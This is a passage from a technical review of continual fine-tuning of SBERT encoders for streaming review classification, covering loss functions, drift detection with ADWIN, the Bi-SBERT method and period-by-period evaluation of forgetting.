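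Contrastive Tension loss does not use the class labels. The program copies the encoder, then encodes one text of each pair with the original and the other with the copy. Training makes the two embeddings more alike when a pair contains the same review twice, and less alike when it contains two different reviews, even if both guests were equally happy. The encoder learns to tell individual reviews apart, which is a different skill from recognising sentiment.

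Online Contrastive loss takes pairs of texts labelled 1 if they belong together and 0 if they do not. According to Sentence Transformers' *Quora Duplicate Questions*, it uses only the difficult pairs in a batch, which are those labelled 1 that lie farther apart than the closest pair labelled 0, and those labelled 0 that lie closer together than the farthest pair labelled 1. Training pulls the difficult pairs labelled 1 together and pushes those labelled 0 apart until their distance reaches a margin, 0.5 by default. With suitable labels, this loss should have much the same effect as Batch All Triplets.

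### The choice of loss function mattered most

The table gives the average final macro F1 with random selection.

| Loss function | Airbnb, 500 texts | Airbnb, 5,000 texts | Yelp, 500 texts | Yelp, 5,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.13 | 75.13 | 44.60 | 44.60 |
| Batch All Triplets | 75.94 | 76.16 | 44.75 | 45.74 |
| Softmax | 75.24 | 75.02 | 43.93 | 45.71 |
| Contrastive Tension | 74.31 | 69.94 | 44.43 | 40.88 |
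| Online Contrastive | 69.92 | 60.90 | 43.73 | 43.91 |

With 5,000 randomly chosen texts, the gap between the best and worst loss functions was 15.3 points on Airbnb and 4.9 on Yelp. With Batch All Triplets loss, changing the selection method moved the score by at most 1.0 point on Airbnb and 0.5 on Yelp. Selection made about as little difference with the other loss functions, except Online Contrastive on Airbnb, where scores ranged from 57.73 to 63.61.

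The best results were 76.64 on Airbnb and 46.19 on Yelp, both with Batch All Triplets loss and 5,000 texts chosen by the class-weighted ratio. They exceed the baselines by 1.5 and 1.6 points, far more than the variation between runs. These scores include the first quarter of the stream, which came before the update, so the gain on the remaining reviews was probably about two points.

Softmax loss made little difference on Airbnb. On Yelp it lowered the score with 500 texts and raised it with 5,000. One likely reason is that its output layer starts with random weights, so the first training steps change the encoder in ways that have little to do with ratings. A short training run might end before the output layer becomes useful.

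The improvements are not evidence that fine-tuning kept the encoder up to date. All the training texts came from the first quarter of the stream, so by the end they were the oldest reviews available. Fine-tuning with Batch All Triplets loss also taught the encoder to recognise star ratings or sentiment labels, which pretraining had not done. That alone could explain a gain of two points, even in a stream without drift. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could fine-tune one encoder on recent reviews and another on the same number of reviews from several years earlier, then compare both on the same later text.

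### Random selection did nearly as well

Garcia and colleagues concluded that the new ratio method, especially its class-weighted version, can find more informative texts. The class-weighted version scored highest in five of the eight pairings of collection and sample size, in one case by 0.01 points. The plain version scored highest in one pairing and random selection in two.

The next table compares random selection with the class-weighted ratio under Batch All Triplets loss, which produced all eight of those top scores. The figures after ± show the spread across the five runs.

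| Texts | Airbnb, random | Airbnb, class-weighted ratio | Yelp, random | Yelp, class-weighted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75.94 ± 0.51 | 75.34 ± 0.25 | 44.75 ± 0.12 | 44.96 ± 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 76.15 ± 0.35 | 75.75 ± 0.33 | 45.18 ± 0.25 | 45.19 ± 0.11 |
| 2,500 | 76.23 ± 0.21 | 76.20 ± 0.35 | 45.47 ± 0.21 | 45.68 ± 0.17 |
| 5,000 | 76.16 ± 0.12 | 76.64 ± 0.32 | 45.74 ± 0.23 | 46.19 ± 0.12 |

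On Airbnb, the new method did worse than random selection with 500 and 1,000 texts, equally well with 2,500 and better with 5,000. Only the two gaps at 5,000 texts, 0.48 and 0.45 points, are larger than the combined spreads of the two methods. These gaps probably reflect a real advantage at that sample size, but five runs is a small number, and these are the most favourable of many possible comparisons. Even with 5,000 texts, random selection achieved about 70% of the new method's improvement over the baseline.

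The plain ratio did no better than random selection. Under Batch All Triplets loss, its difference from random selection ranged from −0.20 to +0.21 points over the eight pairings and averaged zero. One would expect this if most reviews have a ratio close to 1. Class weights alone do not explain the advantage at 5,000 texts either, since on Airbnb the class-weighted versions of length and TF-IDF selection scored slightly below random selection. Perhaps the ratio helps only when the sample contains many reviews from rare classes. A class-weighted random sample would be the obvious comparison.

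### Running time

The best-scoring combination took 545 seconds on Airbnb and 615 on Yelp, about 10% longer than the 497 and 559 seconds without fine-tuning. Cutting the sample from 5,000 texts to 500 saved only 16 seconds on Airbnb and 25 on Yelp. Random selection was the fastest method in six of the eight pairings.

These totals come from a computer with two high-end graphics processors. They also don't show when the delay occurs. Most of it presumably falls at item 50,000, when processing pauses until the new encoder is ready. Garcia and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can become a bottleneck in real-time use. A company could avoid the pause by training a copy of the encoder in the background and switching to it when it is ready.

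### Did two of the loss functions cause forgetting?

Contrastive Tension and Online Contrastive loss lowered the score in nearly every combination. The worst results were 57.73 on Airbnb with Online Contrastive loss and 40.84 on Yelp with Contrastive Tension. Garcia and colleagues assume that these losses made catastrophic forgetting more likely, which they attribute to the loose pairing of the training texts.

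The later reviews presumably resemble the earlier ones in most respects, so a system that does much worse on later text would probably also do worse on earlier text. The damage usually grew with the amount of training. On Airbnb, the score with Contrastive Tension loss and random selection fell from 74.31 with 500 texts to 72.16, 70.76 and finally 69.94 as the number of texts increased.

However, Garcia and colleagues did not re-test the system on earlier text, so they did not measure forgetting. The design also leaves little room for forgetting in the usual sense, where new material displaces old, because the fine-tuning sample came from a buffer that held every review the system had seen. The encoder could lose only what it had learned in pretraining, including the distinctions between happy and unhappy texts that it had picked up as a by-product.

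A lower score could also have other causes, and the published results contain some evidence about each.

### A classifier that no longer fits the embeddings

When fine-tuning moves the embeddings, the SVM's old boundary may no longer fit them, as in the half-turn example.

Whether this could happen depends partly on whether the SVM kept its old boundary after the update. Garcia and colleagues do not say whether it did, and the code they link to only prepares the datasets. In a later experiment on Brazilian news, Imai, Garcia and colleagues did not restart their random forest classifier (*Is it Fine to Tune?*, 2024). On news from 2022 and 2023, an encoder last fine-tuned on texts from 2020 did better than the most recently updated one, and the researchers suspected that the forest's earlier learning was slowing its adaptation. In his thesis, Garcia also treats abrupt changes in the embeddings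 as a risk.

But a temporary mismatch has too small an effect to explain the results. A classifier that calls every Airbnb review positive has a macro F1 of about 32. For the final score to fall from 75.13 to 57.73, the SVM would have to perform that badly for about 80,000 reviews and normally for the rest. The drops under Contrastive Tension loss would require over 20,000 such reviews. In the class-swap simulation, the same kind of SVM learned reversed labels within about a hundred reviews. Batch All Triplets loss presumably also moved the embeddings a good deal, yet the score rose.

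The mismatch could last longer if fine-tuning squeezed the embeddings together. Suppose two classes were 1 unit apart and are now 0.1 units apart. To separate them as clearly as before, a linear SVM needs a weight ten times as large in that direction. With ordinary gradient steps, each update is also only a tenth as large, because it is proportional to the embedding. Recovery then takes about a hundred times as many steps, so a delay of 100 reviews could become 10,000, even though the encoder still separates the classes. This matters most for Online Contrastive loss, which may have squeezed the embeddings this way.

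### Training pairs that work against the task

Contrastive Tension loss pushes apart any two different reviews. On Airbnb, about 90% of random pairs have the same label, nearly always positive, so most of the pushing separated reviews that the SVM has to put in the same class. On Yelp, where the classes are more even, about 30% of random pairs have the same star rating.

If these pairs caused the damage, class-weighted selection should reduce the damage on Airbnb, because it lowers the share of same-label pairs from 90% to between 33 and 41%. Class weighting improved the score by 0.1 to 0.9 points in all twelve comparisons between a weighted method and its class-weighted version. On Yelp, class weights would lower the share only from about 30% to 20%, and they changed the score by less than 0.15 points in either direction.

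The pattern fits this explanation, but it is not specific to Contrastive Tension. On Airbnb, Softmax loss also did better with class weights in eleven of twelve comparisons, perhaps because 90% of its pairs otherwise carry the same label too. Class weights also left most of the damage to Contrastive Tension in place, and with 5,000 texts it still scored more than four points below the baseline. Some of that drop may come from the objective, which trains the encoder to tell every review from every other and does not reward preserving sentiment.

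This account is similar to that of Garcia and colleagues, who also blame the pairs, but the two differ over the word "forgetting". If the training signal works against the task, the system should get worse on all reviews, including those in the fine-tuning sample. Forgetting in the usual sense would leave performance on that sample unchanged or improve it.

### Labels that the loss function ignores

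On Airbnb, Online Contrastive loss lowered the score to 57.73, while Batch All Triplets loss raised it to 76.64. This difference is unexpected, since both losses use the classes to pull some reviews together and push others apart. The way Garcia and colleagues encoded the labels may explain it.

They wanted the labels to reflect how far apart two classes are, so they set

label = 1 − |difference between the classes| / number of classes.

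Two reviews of the same class get a label of 1. The three Airbnb classes are numbered in order, so reviews from neighbouring classes get 0.67 and reviews from opposite classes get 0.33. On Yelp, the labels fall from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as the classes get further apart. No pair gets a 0, because the largest possible difference between class numbers is one less than the number of classes.

The Sentence Transformers documentation specifies labels of exactly 1 or 0 for Online Contrastive loss. Its *Loss Overview* lists graded similarity scores as input for other functions, such as Cosine Similarity loss. In the library's 2026 source code, Online Contrastive loss uses only pairs labelled 1 or 0. If the 2024 version worked the same way and the experiment passed on the fractions unchanged, every pair of reviews from different classes had no effect.

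Take an invented batch with two same-class pairs at distances of 0.2 and 0.6, and two different-class pairs at 0.3 and 0.9. With labels of 1 and 0, the loss includes the same-class pair at 0.6 and the different-class pair at 0.3:

0.6² + (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

The first term pulls same-class pairs together, and the second pushes different-class pairs apart. With fractional labels, the program finds no pairs labelled 0, so only the first term contributes to the loss. The program then selects the same-class pairs that are farther apart than the average of 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. The encoder could bring this loss to zero by giving every review the same embedding, regardless of class.

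The Airbnb results are what one would expect from such a fault, because more training did more damage. With random selection, scores fell from 69.92 to 68.91, 65.61 and 60.90 as the sample grew. The encoder cannot have collapsed completely, because the macro F1 over the last 150,000 reviews was roughly 52 in the worst case, well above the 32 of a classifier that always predicts "positive".

Two results are harder to explain. On Yelp, the same labels lowered the score by only about one point, and larger samples did not increase the drop. On Airbnb, class-weighted selection increased the damage in all twelve comparisons, although it reduces the share of same-class pairs and therefore the amount of pulling. Pulling within all three classes may erase more of what distinguishes them than pulling almost only on positive reviews, but this is a guess made after seeing the results.

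The fault may also never have occurred. If the experiment's code rounded the labels down to whole numbers, every different-class pair would have received a 0 and the loss would have worked as intended. The published code does not include the code that ran the fine-tuning. Until someone checks that code, the Online Contrastive results are poor evidence about either the loss function or forgetting.

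The training loss would not have exposed the problem, because a loss that only pulls embeddings together falls as they become less useful. In a later experiment, Imai and colleagues found that even with Batch All Triplets, the loss did not track macro F1 on held-out texts. They therefore fitted a separate SVM to the embeddings during fine-tuning and kept the new encoder only if macro F1 on 200 held-out texts improved. A similar check would probably have rejected the worst encoders on Airbnb before they were used to label any reviews.

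### Controls that would decide between the explanations

Some of the necessary evidence requires no new training. If Garcia and colleagues kept the individual predictions, they could compute a windowed macro F1 around item 50,000. A mismatched classifier would produce a dip followed by a recovery, while damage to the encoder would produce a drop that lasts to the end of the stream. The other controls require running parts of the experiment again:

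1. Run the system with and without the update on the same stream, once with the old SVM and once with a new one. If starting afresh removes the loss, the old boundary was at fault.
2. Refit the SVM to the old and the updated encoder, after rescaling both sets of embeddings to the same spread, and compare the two on reviews from the first 50,000 items that were kept out of all training. A lower score for the updated encoder would point to lost information.
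3. Repeat Online Contrastive fine-tuning with labels of 1 and 0. If the score rises to the level of Batch All Triplets, the encoding caused the damage.
4. Repeat Contrastive Tension fine-tuning without pushing apart reviews of the same class. This uses the class labels, so it is no longer the original method, but it would show how much harm those pairs do.
5. Test the encoder before and after fine-tuning on the sentence-comparison tasks from its pretraining. A large drop would be direct evidence of forgetting.

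The last test is needed for Batch All Triplets loss too. Its higher score shows that the system got better at labelling the reviews that arrived next. The encoder may still have lost distinctions that sentiment labels don't require, such as whether a guest is complaining about the heating or the Wi-Fi. A company would discover this only when it tried to sort complaints by topic.

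## Fine-tuning triggered by drift detectors

Garcia and colleagues fixed the time of their update in advance, at item 50,000, but a company has to choose when to update. If it fine-tunes every month, it pays for updates in months when nothing has changed, and each of them could damage the encoder. If guests start to write differently the day after an update, the system makes avoidable mistakes for the rest of the month. A drift detector can instead monitor the error rate and start fine-tuning when the rate rises.

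### How ADWIN detects a change

In his thesis, Garcia used ADWIN (short for adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. ADWIN keeps a window of recent losses, 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and the window has no fixed length. At each check, the program does the following:

1. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ losses and a newer part with n₁.
2. It compares the mean losses of the two parts.
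3. If they differ by more than a bound ε, it signals a change and drops the oldest losses.
4. If they don't, it tries the next split. When no split exceeds the bound, the window keeps growing.

ADWIN's window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. To save memory, ADWIN stores sums over blocks of losses, with larger blocks for older losses, and checks for a change only at the boundaries between blocks.

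With n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, the bound is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ).

The parameter δ limits the probability of a false alarm at any one check. The formula includes n because a window of n losses has almost n possible splits, and each is another chance for a false alarm. For two halves of 1,000 losses each and δ = 0.002, m is 500 and ln(4,000,000) is 15.2, so ε = √0.0152 ≈ 0.12. At that window length, a rise in the error rate from 20% to 33% would trigger an alarm, but a rise to 30% would not.

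This bound holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so it is too cautious when errors are rare and the losses vary little. Bifet and Gavaldà also gave a version that uses the variance σ² of the losses. The River software library, which Garcia used with its default δ of 0.002, implements that version with a weaker correction for the number of splits:

ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), where L = ln(2 ln(n)/δ).

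For the same two halves, River's detector signals drift at a gap of about 0.09 when the error rate is 20% and about 0.04 when it is 3%. This makes it more sensitive than a detector using the original bound, but its guarantee against false alarms is weaker.

It is unclear whether ADWIN was the best choice. Garcia picked it after testing detectors on tweets about one football match. Its alarms came closest to the real changes, and it raised fewer false alarms than HDDM and EDDM, two other detectors that monitor errors. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, which contains no text, ADWIN had an average rank of 7.1 among 14 detectors when one class abruptly received another's label, and 7.9 when the change was gradual. SEED did better, with ranks of 1.1 and 1.9. Both versions of HDDM also did better than ADWIN on the abrupt change. ADWIN did well when some items of one class disappeared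 from the stream, with a rank of 4.1 for the abrupt version.

### One detector per class

ADWIN missed expected drifts in streams with more than two classes when Garcia fed it the hits and errors from all classes together. He therefore gave each class its own detector, which received only the results for texts whose true label was that class. He kept a single detector for streams with two classes.

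The Airbnb stream shows why a separate detector for each class can help. Suppose the classifier recognises 63% of the negative reviews, and then a drift makes it miss all of them while nothing else changes. Only 2.5% of reviews are negative, so the overall error rate rises by just 1.6 percentage points, from 2.8 to 4.4%. By River's formula, a single detector that has already processed 50,000 reviews needs about 3,000 more to detect the change. The error rate on negative reviews jumps from 37 to 100%, so a detector for that class needs only about 30 negative reviews, which arrive within about 1,200 reviews overall. But River runs the test only on every 32nd update, which can delay the alarm by up to another 1,300 reviews.

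Separate detectors for each class also react to changes that don't lastingly reduce the classifier's accuracy. After a class swap on Airbnb, the label "positive" belongs to a small group of reviews that the classifier finds difficult. Once the classifier has learned the new labels, it is as accurate overall as before, but the error rate for "positive" has risen from about 1% to 37%. The detector for that class would signal drift and trigger fine-tuning only because the labels were swapped.

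### Three conditions for an update

An ADWIN alarm alone does not start fine-tuning in Garcia's method. Three conditions must hold at the same moment:

1. ADWIN signals a change.
2. Its estimate of the error rate is higher than before the latest item. ADWIN also signals when errors become rarer, and this condition filters out those alarms.
3. The current macro F1 is lower than it was at the previous ADWIN alarm, whether or not that alarm led to an update.

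The third condition is meant to prevent updates while the system is improving. But Garcia computed macro F1 cumulatively, so it reacts slowly to drift. Suppose the cumulative score was 0.70 at the previous alarm and has risen to 0.75 by item 50,000, when drift cuts the score on new items to 0.60. If macro F1 behaved like an average, as accuracy does, the cumulative score would take another 25,000 items to fall below 0.70 and meet the condition.

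ADWIN would raise its alarm long before that, and the third condition would block it. The blocked alarm still resets the comparison value to about 0.75, so a second alarm soon afterwards could pass. But ADWIN may not raise a second alarm, because it drops the old losses after the first and then has only recent ones to compare. Whether the encoder is updated could therefore depend on how many alarms ADWIN raises.

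Rotating labels can make the third condition fail, because they balance the classes over the whole stream and so raise cumulative macro F1. The SVM from the simulated Airbnb streams has a macro F1 of 0.75 at item 50,000, where the labels rotate. If the system also lost all ability to recognise the two rare groups of reviews and always predicted the most common label, its cumulative macro F1 would still rise to 0.79 by item 100,000, and the condition would block an update when the damage was greatest. A windowed macro F1 would avoid both problems.

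An alarm based on errors also doesn't show which part of the system is out of date. The error rate rises both after a class swap, when only the classifier has to adapt, and after a change in vocabulary, when the encoder may need an update.

### Bi-SBERT: two encoders that take turns

Plain fine-tuning replaces the encoder in one step, and every embedding moves at once. Garcia's method, Bi-SBERT, softens the step by using two encoders:

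1. The stream starts with one encoder. The program stores labelled texts in buffers, with a separate buffer for each class if there are more than two.
2. When the three conditions hold, the program draws a sample from the buffers, using the WordPieceToken ratio to favour texts with unfamiliar words. It fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on 90% of the sample and keeps 10% for testing.
3. From then on, both encoders process every text, and the classifier reads the average of the two embeddings.
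4. At the next trigger, the program fine-tunes the older of the two encoders. The result replaces that encoder and now counts as the newer one.

When an update moves one encoder's embedding of a text, the average of the two encoders' embeddings moves only half as far. The encoders also split the updates, so after ten updates each has been fine-tuned five times instead of ten. This should slow forgetting but doesn't stop it. The original encoder stays unchanged only until the second update, when the program fine-tunes it too.

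Averaging can also bring the classes closer together. In the earlier example of a half turn, the old encoder places positive reviews at (1, 0) and the new one places them at (−1, 0). Positive and negative reviews then both average to (0, 0), so no classifier could separate them, although each encoder separates them perfectly. After a quarter turn, the averages for the two classes would be about 71% as far apart as before. Such large rotations are probably rare, because both encoders start from the same weights and train on similar texts.

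Training loss predicts macro F1 poorly, so the program also measures macro F1 during each round of fine-tuning. Before the first pass and after each pass, it fits a new linear SVM to the embeddings of the training texts and computes macro F1 on the 10% held out for testing. It stops after 20 measurements without a new best score and keeps the encoder that scored highest. Because the first measurement comes before any training, the encoder should stay unchanged if fine-tuning never improves the score.

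This check protects against an update that makes the embeddings worse for the current labels, which seems to have happened with Online Contrastive loss on Airbnb. It doesn't test retention, because the test texts come from the same sample as the training texts and the program does not score an earlier period separately. If the buffer still held reviews from before a class swap, it would contain contradictory labels, which would affect both the training and the check.

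### The 26 scenarios

Garcia tested the method on six collections of reviews: one from Airbnb, two from Amazon and three from Yelp. Each was used unaltered and in three altered versions, with class swap, class shift or adjective swap. Airbnb and one Yelp collection, which have dates, also had a version with years removed. This made 26 scenarios, each with five streams of 200,000 reviews. The other four collections have no dates, so their 16 scenarios cannot be used to test how the system handles changes in language over time.

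He compared twelve methods, of which five are basic designs:

- a frozen SBERT encoder with an incremental SVM
- a frozen SBERT encoder with a small neural network as the classifier
- one SBERT encoder that the program fine-tunes after a detected drift, with the same kind of network
- Bi-SBERT with the same kind of network
- a frozen SBERT encoder with AdaNEN, a classifier designed for text streams.

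*A novel neural ensemble architecture for on-the-fly classification of evolving text streams* (Ghahramanian et al., 2024) introduced AdaNEN, a neural network which combines the predictions of several output layers learning at different speeds. A fast layer can adapt soon after a drift, while a slow one is less sensitive to noise. AdaNEN also passes on the outputs of all its hidden layers instead of only the last. In Garcia's experiments, AdaNEN did not change the encoder, so it could not cause forgetting there.

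The other seven methods add a store of word vectors to one of these designs. For each word missing from SBERT's vocabulary, they compute a vector from the encoder's output for the word and up to five neighbours on each side. They then mix the stored vectors into the text's embedding in proportion to the share of unknown words. That share is only about 2.5% on Airbnb and 5% on the Yelp Full collection, so the embeddings hardly change. With a frozen encoder and an SVM, the addition raised macro F1 on Airbnb under class swap from 84.54 to 84.64 and running time from 624 to 2,409 seconds.

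Bi-SBERT ranked first in 11 of 26 scenarios (about 42%) in a comparison with ten other methods. If all eleven methods were equally good, each would come first in two or three. The table gives the highest average macro F1 in a selection of scenarios and, where Garcia states it, the spread across the five streams.

| Collection and drift | Best method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb, unaltered | Bi-SBERT with word vectors | 68.91 ± 0.66 |
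| Airbnb, class swap | AdaNEN | 84.94 ± 0.22 |
| Amazon Polarity, unaltered | Frozen encoder, network, word vectors | 82.68 |
| Amazon Reviews, unaltered | Bi-SBERT | 43.68 |
| Yelp, unaltered | Plain fine-tuning | 50.04 ± 0.74 |
| Yelp, class shift | AdaNEN with word vectors | 62.17 ± 0.09 |
| Yelp, adjective swap | Bi-SBERT | 45.83 ± 0.81 |
| Yelp Full, class swap | Bi-SBERT | 51.15 ± 0.16 |

The methods that ranked first often did so by a small margin. On the unaltered Yelp streams, plain fine-tuning scored 50.04 ± 0.74, Bi-SBERT 49.83 ± 0.23 and AdaNEN 49.71 ± 0.05, so fine-tuning the encoder gained at most a third of a point over a good classifier on a frozen one. The spreads differed more than the scores. Bi-SBERT's results varied about a third as much as those of plain fine-tuning, which would make sense if averaging two encoders softens the effect of a bad update.

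Plain fine-tuning sometimes performed poorly. With word vectors, its macro F1 on Amazon Reviews under class swap ranged from 37 to 44, while most other methods stayed between 41 and 44. Garcia suspects that the detectors triggered too many rounds of fine-tuning in some such runs. That would be consistent with cumulative damage to the encoder, but he did not re-test the encoders on earlier text.

On some streams, the choice of classifier mattered more than fine-tuning. Under class shift on Amazon Reviews, most methods averaged between 42 and 44, but the frozen encoder with an SVM stayed below 37. Replacing the SVM with a neural network improved the score more than any kind of fine-tuning did.

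In some scenarios, the drift detector probably never triggered fine-tuning in Bi-SBERT. One variant adds word vectors only after fine-tuning, and on the unaltered Amazon Polarity streams its macro F1 was exactly the same as without the vectors, so Garcia concludes that the detector raised no alarm. Scores were also tied under class swap, and he suspects that the detector raised few or no alarms there either, even though every label had changed. Fine-tuning was arguably unnecessary in that case, since a class swap gives the encoder nothing to learn. Without fine-tuning, Bi-SBERT is just a frozen encoder with a classifier, so its scores in such scenarios are not evidence for or against using two encoders.

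Cerqueira and colleagues warn that judging a detector by whether retraining after its alarms improves predictions confuses the detector's quality with the model's ability to adapt. Garcia's final scores also depend on the trigger conditions, the choice of texts, the fine-tuning and the averaging. The comparison with plain fine-tuning isolates the effect of the second encoder only if both methods used the same conditions, but he describes the extra conditions as part of Bi-SBERT.

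His other analyses don't settle this. The ablation study, which tests what each part of a method contributes, covers the settings of the word-vector store: how many neighbouring words it uses, how it combines the vectors, how many words it holds and how many vectors it keeps for each. The significance tests compare methods with and without word vectors, so they do not test Bi-SBERT against AdaNEN or plain fine-tuning. A run that fine-tunes as often as the detector did, but at fixed intervals, would be a useful addition. If it scored as well, the detector's timing would have contributed nothing.

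Bi-SBERT is also slow, because every text passes through two encoders. AdaNEN processed a Yelp stream with adjective swap in about 1,115 seconds, or 5.6 milliseconds per review. The slowest variant of Bi-SBERT, which updates its word vectors after every review, took from under 8,000 to over 10,000 seconds on Yelp streams with class shift, or from under 40 to over 50 milliseconds per review. Garcia also acknowledges that he tested only SBERT, for lack of time and hardware, so the results may not carry over to other encoders.

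### Monitoring the text instead of the errors

ADWIN needs the true label of every text, and labels may come late or never. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (Amba Hombaiah et al., 2021), which studies how to keep BERT up to date on tweets from 2013 to 2019, proposes a trigger that needs no labels. A program hides some words in each new tweet, has BERT predict them, and computes a loss from the probability BERT gave the correct words. If the average loss rises from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, the typical probability of a hidden word has fallen from about 14% to 8%. A clear rise in this loss would start a new round of training.

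They originally developed the loss as one of three ways to choose training texts, and all three gave similar results. They recommend the loss because a running system can compute it in real time, and they expect it to trigger updates at better times than a fixed schedule would. This benefit is plausible but has not yet been tested, as they left tests of the automatic trigger to future work.

The masked-word loss and ADWIN each detect changes that the other misses. A surge of new slang raises the masked-word loss even if the classifier still gets every label right, so a company might fine-tune for no benefit. A class swap sharply raises the error rate but leaves the loss the same, because the texts have not changed. The company could use the two signals together. If errors rise and the masked-word loss doesn't, the problem is more likely in the classifier, and there is little reason to update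 the encoder.

Amba Hombaiah and colleagues also compare the current model with an earlier version, which helps them find the content that has changed most and avoid wasting training on tweets the model already handles well. The comparison measures how much the model has changed, but not whether it has got worse at anything. Computing the same masked-word loss on a fixed set of old tweets after every update could provide part of a retention test. This would require no labels, and a rise in the loss would suggest forgetting but not prove it, because language-model loss and task accuracy can move in different directions.

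### Gates that reject harmful updates

Another safeguard is a validation gate after training. The program fine-tunes a copy of the encoder, tests it on held-out labelled texts, and deploys the copy only if it passes. Bi-SBERT's early stopping works much like a gate within each round of training. A separate gate can also catch a mismatch between the new embeddings and the classifier that uses them, because it can test the whole system.

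A gate protects accuracy only on the kinds of text it tests. In the invented example of the system trained in 2019, a gate that tests only current reviews would let through the update that lowered accuracy on old ones by fifteen points. If the gate also required that accuracy on the 2019 reviews fall by no more than three points, it would block that update, and the engineer could try again with some older reviews mixed into the training set.

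A gate that rejects updates when accuracy on old texts drops by more than three points needs enough of those texts. With 200 texts and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points, so the gate would often reject harmless updates and let harmful ones pass. With 2,000 texts, the standard error is 0.9 points. Someone also has to check that the old labels are still valid, because after real drift, a gate that scores updates against outdated labels would block the updates the system needs.

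## Evidence from text ordered by its real dates

A gate that tests an updated encoder on old reviews needs dated texts. Collections of dated tweets, news and web pages allow such tests for every period they cover, and any drift in them is real. Researchers usually don't know when the drift began or what caused it, so they compare performance across whole periods instead of looking for a drop after a particular item.

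### The period-by-period matrix

The usual design has four steps:

1. Divide the collection into periods and hold out test texts from each.
2. Train the model on the first period.
3. Test it on every period, including the later ones.
4. Update it on the next period, test it on every period again, and repeat.

The scores form a matrix with a row for each model version and a column for each test period. The figures below are invented percentages of correct labels.

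| Version of the model | Reviews from 2023 | Reviews from 2024 | Reviews from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training on reviews | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| After training on 2023 | 80 | 75 | 69 |
| After updating on 2024 | 78 | 81 | 74 |
| After updating on 2025 | 71 | 79 | 82 |

Without updates, the model trained on 2023 reviews labels 80% of that year's reviews correctly, then 75% for 2024 and 69% for 2025. The 2025 reviews might simply be harder, though, since each score in a row comes from different texts. Scores in the same column come from the same texts. In the 2025 column, the model updated on that year's reviews scores 82%, so the model without updates is 13 points below what training can achieve.

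The columns also show adaptation and forgetting. Updating on 2024 reviews raised the score for that year from 75 to 81, and updating on 2025 reviews raised that year's score from 74 to 82. Meanwhile, the score fell from 80 to 71 on 2023 reviews and from 81 to 79 on 2024 reviews. Backward transfer, the average of these two changes, is −5.5 points.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) pairs backward transfer with forward transfer, which measures how much earlier training helps on a period before the model trains on it. With R(i, j) for the score on period j after update i, R(0, j) for the score before any training, and K periods,

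forward transfer = the mean of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over k = 2, …, K.

In the example this is (7 + 8)/2 = 7.5 points. A test-then-train evaluation by period would record the same scores R(k − 1, k), which are 75 for 2024 and 74 for 2025. If the final model had labelled only 40% of the 2023 reviews correctly, neither score would change.

Language models are pretrained on text up to a cutoff date, so a model with a 2024 cutoff may already have been trained on text about everything in a test set from 2020. Such a test can still show forgetting, but it does not show how well the model handles text written after its cutoff.

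### Old encoders and old labels

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used an early version of this design in *Lifelong Pretraining*. They trained RoBERTa to predict hidden words in tweets from 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020 in turn, then fine-tuned it on labelled tweets to predict hashtags or emojis. For comparison, they trained copies on tweets from a single year.

| Training on tweets before fine-tuning | Hashtags, 2018 | Hashtags, 2020 | Emojis, 2018 | Emojis, 2020 |
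|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 56.4 | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| 2014 only | 56.2 | 59.6 | 28.9 | 27.0 |
| Test year only | 56.6 | 59.9 | 29.1 | 27.2 |
| All four years in order | 56.8 | 59.9 | 29.3 | 27.7 |

The hashtag figures are a ranking score and the emoji figures are macro F1, both out of 100. Training on tweets of any age helped a lot, but tweets from the right year added less than half a point over tweets from 2014. If the same is true of reviews, little of the gain from mid-stream fine-tuning on Airbnb and Yelp came from using recent text.

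Old labels lowered scores far more. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the fully updated model on hashtags from 2014 and tested it on data from 2020, it scored 44.0, compared with 59.9 after fine-tuning on labels from 2020. Hashtags come and go quickly, so the gap would probably be smaller for star ratings. Still, the result supports updating the classifier with every new label, as stream systems do.

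Jin and colleagues tested retention on research papers from four fields, starting with biomedicine and ending with physics, rather than on the tweets, because they saw little practical need for good performance on outdated tweets. On a task that classifies sentences from medical abstracts, RoBERTa scored 78.1 originally, 81.1 after training on biomedical papers and 79.6 after all four fields, losing half of its gain. Distillation, which penalizes a model for departing from its previous version's outputs, kept the final score at 81.2. These results concern changes of subject, which are usually larger than the changes between one year and the next.

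### Classifiers on dated tweets

Chuang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Domain Adaptation of Pretrained Language Models for Text Classification*, trained BERT-large to recognise tweets that opposed COVID-19 vaccination. Their dataset has 5,002 tweets from December 2020 to June 2022. A model trained on the first six months initially scored a macro F1 of 0.654 but averaged 0.509 over the next 13 months. A model that also trained on true labels from the later months averaged 0.687, so the later tweets were not inherently harder.

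True labels are expensive, so Chuang and colleagues tried self-training, in which the model labels new tweets itself:

1. Train a model on the tweets in a buffer, repeating examples of the rarer class until the classes are equal.
2. Use it to label the tweets from the next period.
3. Add those tweets and their predicted labels to the buffer, and start again with a new model.

With a buffer that kept every tweet, average macro F1 rose to 0.611, which closed 57% of the gap between a model with no updates and one updated with true labels. A fixed-size buffer that discarded the oldest tweets reached 0.569. Keeping old examples is a form of replay, and here it improved performance on new text. Labelling all the later tweets at once with the first model gave 0.460, worse than no update. Step-by-step labelling probably works better because each model labels only tweets slightly newer than those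 it was trained on. Without class balancing, the buffer that kept every tweet reached only 0.511.

A larger model, FLAN-T5-XXL, gained much less from updates. It scored 0.795 without updates, 0.821 with the cumulative buffer and 0.841 with true labels. BERT-large is an old model, so the size of its decline is a poor guide to how fast current models become outdated.

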